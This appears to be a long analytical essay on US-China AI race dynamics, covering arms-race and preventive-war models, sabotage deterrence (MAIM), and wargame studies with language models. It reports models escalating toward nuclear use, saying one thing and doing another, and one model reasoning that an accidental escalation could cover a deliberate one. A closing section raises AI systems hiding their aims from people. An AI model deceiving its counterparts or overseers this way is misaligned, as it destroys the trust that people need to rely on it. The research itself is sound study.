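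The United States and China are each unsure how much the other's leaders dislike the idea of a race, and whether AI will let an attacker disarm its victim. Talks might help with the first question. They are less likely to settle the second, because each side has an incentive to claim whatever would make the other hold back.

### Spirals, traps and cycles

A race over AI would last for years, and each side would watch the other and respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, study what happens when two states deal with each other repeatedly. They give separate meanings to three words that people often use loosely:

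- *Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities.
- *Misperception* is an imperfect view of what the rival has done.
- *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how much it now trusts you.

A state might misread its rival's policy if, for example, a junior commander acted more aggressively than his government wanted. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers without orders could cause the same mistake.

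In the model, two states take turns moving first. The first mover chooses restraint or racing, and the other state responds to what it sees. Restraint sometimes looks like racing, but racing never looks like restraint. A peaceful state gets a payoff of 1 from mutual restraint and 0 from mutual racing, and a hostile state always races.

Suppose A and B are both peaceful, but each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile. Restraint is mistaken for racing 5% of the time, and a state that restrains while the other races gets a payoff of −1. With these numbers, a state will restrain first only if it thinks the chance that the other is hostile is at most 47%. Now suppose A restrains and B mistakes this for racing.

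1. B's estimate that A is hostile jumps from 10% to 69%, so B races.
2. A sees B racing and does not know why. B may be hostile, B may have misread A's earlier restraint, or A may be misreading B now. A's estimate that B is hostile rises to 53%.
3. This is above 47%, so A races too.
4. B takes this as what it expected, and both keep racing.

One mistake has started a spiral that never ends, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a trap. It arises only because B misperceived A's behavior and A cannot tell that B is reacting to something A never did.

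If A could see that B had misread it, A would have an innocent explanation for B's racing and would still put the chance that B is hostile at 10%. A would restrain again at its next turn, and B would see this correctly 95% of the time. B would then know that A is peaceful, because a hostile state never restrains. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful states always eventually return to cooperation if both can see each misperception. Private misperceptions do more lasting harm because they leave the two sides with different accounts of what happened.

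They see something similar in the dispute over Taiwan. At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that American policy had not changed but China's apparently had. China's defence minister told the same conference that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo.

After an unexplained AI attack, the victim could try to make its interpretation public by telling the other government what it thinks happened. If it silently starts a crash programme instead, the other government sees only the programme. But a complaint is weak evidence, because a hostile government could invent one to excuse a programme it wanted anyway. Observations that both sides can check would fit the model better than an announcement.

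A trap can end if leaders forget the past. Suppose each new set of leaders knows only what the rival did last. The longer two states have dealt with each other, the more chances they have had to start fighting by mistake, so conflict is weaker evidence that the rival is hostile. In the example above, the estimated probability that the rival is hostile has fallen to 44% after three turns, and a peaceful state tries restraint again. Peace then lasts until the next mistake, and the cycle repeats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onwards, with periods of peace between them.

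Making mistakes rarer reduces conflict surprisingly little in this version. If restraint looks like racing only 0.1% of the time, apparent racing is much stronger evidence of hostility, so peaceful states wait 118 turns rather than 3 before they try restraint again. Making mistakes fifty times rarer reduces the time in conflict only from about 10% of turns to about 6%.

These results assume that each state cares only about the current turn. A government that thought further ahead might hold back once, at some risk, to find out whether its rival was peaceful. Permanent traps are therefore probably rarer in practice than in the model.

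Taking turns can also make peace easier. If racing alone is worth 0.5 in this example, two states that choose at the same time can both hold back only if each thinks the other is at most 33% likely to be hostile. When they move in turn, the limit for the first state rises to 47%, because it knows that if it races, the other will probably see this and race too.

### How well the models fit AI

The cascade model has only two states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defends that simplification on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. But a third serious competitor could make a large difference. Suppose a state loses *d* if any rival arms while it does not, and gains *m* only if it alone arms. When *d* is 0.55, the chance that each state arms rises from 10% with one rival to 32% with two and 48% with three. With more rivals, a state has to worry about the most aggressive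 one rather than an average one. If companies inside each country also race one another, the two-player result is probably too optimistic.

It also treats racing as a single decision, but governments and companies can change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the best AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms can sustain constant racing but not restraint. At intermediate levels they can sustain either, and at high levels only restraint.

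Restraint is easier to sustain when each firm can keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and race if the other breaks away. The threat to race in response is weaker if firms can hide their best models. Suppose the safe pace is half of a firm's top speed and a firm can keep new models secret for six months. A firm that starts racing in secret will have a lead worth three months of work at top speed by the time its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes restraint impossible to sustain.

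Stopping for good is harder than slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At moderate trust, faster detection can make immediate stopping unstable, because each firm loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

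The assumption that most needs checking is that one state's arming encourages the other's. This holds only when *d* is larger than *m*. If *m* is larger, some states will arm against an unarmed rival but not against an armed one. With *m* at 0.55 and *d* at 0.05, for instance, 55% of states would arm if they were sure the rival would not, but only 37% do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar case, in which a leader pauses because it fears catastrophe. The state behind it races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake, so more trust in the leader's restraint would not stop that race.

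There may also be no trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models states that each value their own capability minus some multiple of their rival's. A state that pauses always loses ground, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and neither reassurance nor nonbinding messages can help.

If racing risks disaster for everyone, a second racer may add to that risk. If *h* is the extra harm to a state from joining a race that its rival has already begun, the state arms when *c* is below *m* + *q*(*d* − *h* − *m*), so *h* offsets *d*. In the original example, everyone armed when *d* was 1.00. An *h* of only 0.05 would reduce the share of states that arm to 50%, and an *h* of 0.45 would reduce it to 10%. A modest rise in leaders' fear of a two-sided race could therefore do as much to stop a cascade as a modest rise in their fear of falling behind does to start one.

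## Why a state might attack before a rival's AI matures

A state that fears falling behind in AI could try to stop its rival by force instead of racing it. It could wreck data centres or, in the extreme, go to war. Suspicion makes such a preventive attack more tempting, but the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a state can have reason to attack even when it knows everything about its rival.

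### War with nothing hidden

Most formal theories explain war by the information that states hide from each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that this gives a strange account of some wars. In such theories, a state content with the status quo that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always concede it, because fighting would leave it worse off. But for most of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions. They went to war once they were fairly sure what he wanted and were unwilling to give it to him, so learning more about him made war more likely.

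Good enough evidence that both sides have peaceful motives could stop a spiral, but it may not stop a preventive war. The declining state may know that its rival is peaceful today and exactly how strong it will become, and still attack because of the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know the rising state's guarantee would be worthless once it was dominant.

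Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* models two states that divide a stream of benefits over time. They can make binding deals about today's benefits but not about future ones. Suppose A is about to build much stronger AI than B. Today's benefits are worth 25 and future benefits are worth 75. B would have a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later, and war would cost it 10. Once A is ahead, it will set the terms and offer B no more than B could get by fighting.

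- If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.
- If B waits, A can give it all of today's 25. Later, B could get only 0.2 × 75 − 10 = 5 by fighting, so A will concede 5. B gets at most 30.

B therefore attacks. A would be willing to promise B 16 of the 75 at stake in the future, enough to make B wait. But once A is ahead, it will have no reason to give B more than 5.

In this version of the model, B attacks when the value of fighting falls by more than today's stakes. Here it falls by 35, from 40 to 5, and A has only 25 to offer. Powell notes that anything letting A hand over more today, such as loans or foreign aid, would help prevent an attack.

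B gains from attacking only if the shift in power is large. If its chance of winning would fall only to 40%, it would do better to wait. How large the shift must be also depends on B's bargaining position. If war would also cost A 10, and B could claim all the savings from avoiding a later war, B would attack only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall below about 7%. Powell accepts that such large shifts may seem implausible, partly because a weakening state can usually spend more on its forces. Some fear that self-improving AI could produce a shift of this size too quickly for extra spending to offset.

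An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that, in Powell's analysis, a state that holds back gives its opponent that advantage, which amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. But it is less clear how fighting would solve the problem, because a rival that survives can rebuild.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that doesn't depend on a sudden shift in power. A state may prefer war if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An AI race that required ever more chips and electricity could make war more attractive for this reason, even if neither side pulled ahead.

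### How sure a state would have to be

No government knows whether AI will shift power this much. If it does not, B's chance of winning stays at 50%, and waiting could be worth 25 + 0.5 × 75 − 10 = 52.5. If B assigns probability *s* to the shift, waiting is worth up to 52.5 − 22.5*s*. B attacks only if this is less than 40, which requires *s* to be above about 56%.

Ambiguity can therefore hold B back, but it can also produce false alarms. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is close to a decisive breakthrough. B's spies then report that A's largest data centre has stopped serving customers. If this would happen 90% of the time when A was close and 20% of the time when it was not, B's estimate rises to 66% and B attacks. About a third of such attacks would be mistaken, because A was not close to a breakthrough. If better intelligence cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, about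 one in nine attacks would be mistaken.

The costs of war matter as much as the estimate. If war cost B more than 25, B would never attack, because accepting 25 today and nothing later would be better than fighting. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would surely cost more than that, so a smaller attack is the more plausible danger.

Suppose B could sabotage A's project with few resources, and that this would always prevent the shift but have a 20% chance of starting a war. Sabotage would then be worth 0.8 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 50 to B, which is better than waiting if *s* is above 11%. Even if the sabotage worked half the time, B would need to be only about 19% sure. A milder form of attack therefore makes B willing to act on much weaker suspicion.

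### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the temptation to sabotage can keep the peace. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has less reason to try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) base their argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research without people. They argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into sole possession of superintelligence, or leave nobody in control of the result. Either outcome would threaten other states, and no assurance of peaceful use would satisfy them. Those states also have the means to act, because the largest data centres are hard to put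 underground given their size and heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat can work without proof of who carried out the sabotage, since expecting to lose its project may be enough to make a state hold back.

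Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists options for sabotage in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. A state can begin with the milder options, which would warn the target and leave time to negotiate.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The United States would lose its project whether it gave it up or China wrecked it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined racer, which would have to spend heavily on protection. Delaney's better answer is that China might limit its own AI in exchange for American restraint. The United States would then get something for backing down that it would not get if its project were sabotaged. But this requires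 a deal that each side can verify.

Another dispute is over what sabotage could achieve. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection to a plan to destroy a country's AI industry, but a weaker one to a plan to delay a single project by six months. A delay leaves the underlying problem in place, though, so the saboteur may have to attack again, risking war each time.

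### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Much of the pressure to attack comes from the fear that superintelligence would let its owner ignore other countries' nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that superintelligence would not do this. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy virtually all of its rival's weapons at once or stop almost every one the rival launched.

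A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and destroy them at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work the first time, without a rehearsal. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success, since it would have no data from real attempts. The defender could also add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

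Missile defence faces similar obstacles. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could likewise smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory and hide them there. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

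Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win by force. He compares conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If nuclear weapons continue to deter stronger states, a country with much weaker AI could still protect what it cares about most, so fear for its survival would be a poor reason to attack.

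The point about rehearsal is especially strong because it does not depend on how clever the AI is. Fearon has fewer answers to more speculative threats, and he admits he does not know how to counter an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also accepts that better AI could make existing nuclear forces less secure until their owner adapted, and that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike. AI might help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear rival, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

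Fearon's argument also does not address the fear that someone will lose control of superintelligence. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and an escaped AI might have none. A state that fully accepted his argument could still want to sabotage a rival's project if it expected the AI to escape.

### A false fear can be enough

Fearon's argument can prevent an attack only if leaders believe it. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect from AI matters more for stability than what AI can do. The 56% threshold illustrates his point, because it applies to B's estimate of a shift, even if that estimate is wrong. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they started a disastrous war.

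The country in the lead can influence this fear. Mueller advises the United States to avoid overselling AI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He acknowledges that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it, and more influence on public expectations than the government has. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would itself be a serious danger.

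Threats of retaliation may not do much to reassure the state leading the AI race. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might be happy to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. The leader would then have to threaten something worse than equal damage, and its rival might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat over a limited cyberattack.

But even a frightened government may choose to wait. China might be content to copy American companies' discoveries and put them to use faster. Wrecking American laboratories would then destroy a source of discoveries that China needed. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. This is less reassuring if they agree with the Chinese military researchers who treated DeepMind's abilities as American state power.

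### How likely is a preventive war?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly can attack from a position of strength, whereas a state trying to prevent one has to attack a rival that is already ahead.

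RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, gives more general grounds for optimism. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. These are good reasons, but they draw on experience from a time when nobody expected nuclear deterrence to stop working. Leaders who believed AI was about to neutralize their nuclear weapons would have less reason for restraint.

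Delaney's estimates look more alarming. They concern what would happen if the United States approached superintelligence alone:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would sabotage the project and the United States would not back down.

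These are one researcher's judgements, and they do not contradict the RAND finding, because Delaney counts cyberattacks as sabotage and the United States could refuse to back down without going to war. If both assessments are roughly right, limited sabotage is much more likely than a deliberate preventive war, but sabotage could still lead to a war that neither side wanted.

### Drawing a line that a rival can see

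A threat of sabotage works best if the target knows what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI research that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. But AI can take over research gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could also add computing power little by little, so that no single step would seem worth attacking over.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone can see when a power grid fails, but outsiders cannot see how much of a company's research its AI is doing. Even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, could not measure precisely how much AI was speeding up the company's research.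 A foreign intelligence service would have to judge whether a rival had crossed the line with much less access.

A state might also have to judge quickly. Some critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Mazarr expects progress towards superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance. He sees little sign that the United States or China currently expects such a moment. METR's finding that AI has begun to speed up AI research makes a sudden jump somewhat easier to imagine. But a country would still have to turn better AI into weapons and train its armed forces to use them, which would give its rivals more time.

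Mazarr fears that under MAIM each government would study the other's research almost to the point of paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They are right that states would be tempted to attack early even without MAIM, and talks about where each side draws its lines could prevent some mistakes. But they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-preservation. That would reduce the political consequences of sabotage, so states would act on weaker evidence.

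### How the threat looks to its target

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a state that seeks total dominance, but a state racing only out of fear would see it as an unprovoked attack. If American officials found Chinese malware in a data centre's power supply, they could not easily tell whether China meant to stop a dangerous AI project or to cripple the United States in a war over Taiwan. The same access would serve both purposes, so even preparing to enforce MAIM could start a spiral.

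Defences create a similar problem, since MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway and ignores repeated warnings and demands for openness, they would consider its hostile intentions amply confirmed. But a state that fears sabotage has an innocent reason to protect its data centres, and the warnings may themselves involve sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's inference resembles Acheson's belief that only an aggressor had cause to fear NATO. The nuclear precedent gives them some support, however, because Russia worries about American missile defences even though these cannot attack anyone by themselves.

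Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which left neither with a good reason to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on keeping a first strike possible. He recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities so that attacking them would achieve little, and that both countries promise not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making AI industries more resilient. Most such measures add little to a state's ability to attack, so they are less provocative than new weapons.

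A rival's response to this resilience depends on how frightened it already is. In the worked example, a state that is 30% sure of a decisive shift would choose sabotage over waiting, but would wait if sabotage were impossible. A state that is 80% sure would go to war if sabotage were impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country such as Russia, with weak AI of its own, might go to war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

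## Experiments on suspicion and escalation, with people and with language models

Theories of arms races assume that people reason about what a rival expects them to do, and arm if their conclusion worries them. Economists have tested this assumption with games that students play for small sums of money. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary governments, partly because real governments have begun to use them for advice.

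### Students in an arms race

In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) turned Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game into an experiment with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once with an anonymous partner. The screen labelled the choices X and Y, so nobody knew that X stood for arming. Each player had a 10% chance of a low cost of arming, a 40% chance of a middle cost and a 50% chance of a high one. A low cost made arming the better choice whatever the partner did. Players knew these odds and their own cost, but not their partner's.

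In one version the high cost was 9 points, and high-cost players could reasonably choose not to arm. In another, Khan set it at 8 so that fear of the few hostile players would spread to everyone. In the first version, 22 of 40 players armed, compared with 26 of 40 in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Khan suggests that players did not follow the chain of beliefs far enough for fear to spread.

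This was a weak test of the cascade, because a cost of 8 gives players barely any incentive to arm. If a high-cost player expects the low- and middle-cost half of the players to arm and the other half to hold back, either choice earns 8.5 points on average. Every version included the same 10% of hostile players, so we cannot tell how much they increased arming. Still, more than half of the players armed, although only about a tenth had reason to do so whatever their partner did. Players who expected their partner to arm were more likely to arm, as the theory predicts. However, Khan asked about expectations after the choice, when players may have wanted to justify it.

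Talking had a much larger effect. When partners could exchange free-form messages before choosing, only 3 of 40 players armed in either version, about as many as the hostile players alone would account for. In Baliga and Sjöström's theory, talk works because players in the middle group identify themselves by saying "Hawk". Khan's players could write whatever they liked, so the experiment supports the theory's prediction but doesn't show that its explanation is right. Some players may have disliked breaking a promise to a fellow participant for average winnings of £7.10. A government that expected a decisive advantage would have far more to gain from lying.

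Khan also tested whether an outsider can provoke a conflict, as the extremist does in Baliga and Sjöström's later model. Some groups chose the aggressive option more often after a third person recommended a choice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### A visible lead invites attack

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, let 228 students in Australia attack each other as well as arm. Each pair played together for 13 rounds. In nearly every round, each player earned money and could buy one weapon for A$1. Players could also strike for A$1.50. If the better-armed player struck, the victim lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If they were equally armed, a strike ruined both. Attackers took nothing from their victims, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never arm or strike.

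| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on arms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 | A$7.22 |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 | A$7.60 |
| One side starts half a weapon ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 | A$2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 | A$3.27 |

When arsenals were visible, one player got ahead in 17 of the 29 equal-start pairs. The leader attacked in 13 of those pairs, usually at once. When arsenals were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs without knowing it, and all 16 stayed at peace. This fits the idea that doubt about a rival's strength can deter an attack. But players who could hide their weapons spent about as much on them as players who could not. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity, by contrast, secrecy gives a weak state less reason to arm.

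Strikes were most likely when the lead was narrow. When one player had a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came with the players only half a weapon apart, while most of the pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half. A leader with a comfortable margin could wait to see what the other player did. If governments behave the same way, they may be more tempted to attack when their lead in AI is a few months than when it is several years. The experiment provides no evidence about attacks by the weaker side, because a player with fewer weapons who struck destroyed only itself.

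In the trade version, partners bargained each round over A$7, and a strike ended the bargaining for good. Trade cut strikes from 70% of pairs to 27% but did not reduce spending on arms. Fear seems to explain much of the violence. Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier game, from 2014, in which a strike gave the attacker only protection from being struck, and up to 80% of players still attacked.

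### Language models as governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early simulation. In each run, a single language model played eight imaginary nations, which chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the story began without a conflict. The nations they played tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

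A year later, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in a simpler version of the same wargame. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's output less random cut it by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800 can halve the escalation score, a careless addition of the same length might well raise it. The score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer ones may have given up things their governments wanted.

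Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. According to a summary by other researchers, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than when they reason in English.

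*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a very simple game, which makes it easier to see what drives the attacks. Copies of four models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The study ran 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
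| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% |

Attacking a peaceful opponent brought the best result, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and we cannot infer from it how the models would act in a trust dilemma. The models may also have been applying textbook theory. When they knew the number of rounds, several reasoned backwards from the last one, where the opponent can no longer retaliate, and concluded that they should attack immediately.

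The effect of messages resembles Khan's result but must have a different cause, because players saw each other's messages only in later rounds and nearly all the wars began in the first. First-round wars fell from 51 games to 33 when messages were allowed, so the prospect of talking, or simply the mention of it in the prompt, must have caused the drop. The choice of model mattered as much as the rules. GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of its games and Claude Sonnet in 33%.

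### Saying one thing and doing another

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three models through 21 simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Two models led rival nuclear powers and moved at the same time. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
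3. It announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could be different.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it.

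The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70% of its middle-level moves and 60% of its high-level ones. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Honesty about small matters is therefore poor evidence of good intentions if a hostile player loses nothing by it. Kydd's model of reassurance avoids this problem by requiring first steps that would be too great a sacrifice for a hostile state.

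The models were often good at predicting each other, but they misread intentions at important moments. Claude habitually went further than it had announced, which GPT-5.2 attributed to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed it was deliberate. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide a real strike, but then predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

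Accidents of this kind occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows how such private mistakes can trap two peaceful states in conflict. In Payne's games, they also helped less peaceful players. Claude, for example, reasoned that its own accidental escalation could serve as cover for a deliberate one.

Much of this violence may come from the rules. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model that made a concession usually lost ground. The briefings also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. When Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, or GPT-5.2 called Gemini erratic, each was partly repeating its briefing. Payne answers that the models behaved very differently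 under identical briefings, and that each behaved consistently whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would escalate as much under other rules.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the setting. It lost every open-ended game against another model, mostly through restraint, but won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so time pressure may not have been the cause. In a game with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Models escalated even less in Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), where they faced geopolitical crises and chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions.

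### Models as advisers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so models are more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models as advisers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers put real countries into them and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

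In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was tested both in this study and in Payne's, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. But the gap is so large that the test design probably explains a good part of it.

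The advice was also inconsistent. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. An official who already wanted to make a threat could often ask again until the model recommended one.

Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. It may also reflect what the models learned about those countries in training. If so, a government that used a model to predict a rival's next move could have its own suspicions repeated back to it.

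On arms control, the models had to choose between cooperating and refusing, and two of them refused about 70% of the time. These refusals don't necessarily show hostility, because the questions didn't offer conditional cooperation, which is the natural answer in a trust dilemma. When the researchers later allowed models to reject both answers, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

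None of these figures shows whether a model is more dangerous than the officials it would advise. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people. The best comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

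Survey experiments can measure how people react to a rival's AI. Payne cites one by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that a nuclear threat can be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader has less power to back down. The purpose of such a threat is obvious, so the result does not show whether officials or the public find a foreign AI programme more alarming when its purpose or abilities are unclear. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same programme and vary only how much they reveal about it.

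Simulated play is most useful for finding faults. If a model changes its advice on a nuclear threat when someone repeats the question, a government has good reason not to rely on it, whatever its officials are like. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence that a model is reliable. GPT-5.2, for example, looked harmless until it faced a deadline. Simulations among models also cannot show how likely a real government is to escalate, because that depends on what officials ask, which answers they pass on and whether the leader listens. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials will come to follow a model's advice with little thought, in which case the model would effectively make the decisions. Testing this would require experiments in which officials use the model, instructions and documents they would have in a crisis.

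## When the AI system is itself a party

States fear each other partly because no government can directly verify a rival's intentions. People can copy, test, retrain or delete an AI system. These powers might make trust easier to build than it is between states, but they also give an AI system with its own aims a reason to fear people and hide those aims from them.

### What it takes to be a party

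In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein sets three conditions for an AI system to count as a party. It must have goals that can conflict with ours, reason strategically by predicting what others will do and planning around it, and have roughly human-level power. A much weaker system poses little danger, and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain with us.

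The list includes neither consciousness nor an AI government. Goldstein thinks AI systems might form one, perhaps starting with strikes against the companies that use them and moving on to taxes and police. But a swarm of copies, or even a single system, could fight something like a civil war without a government.

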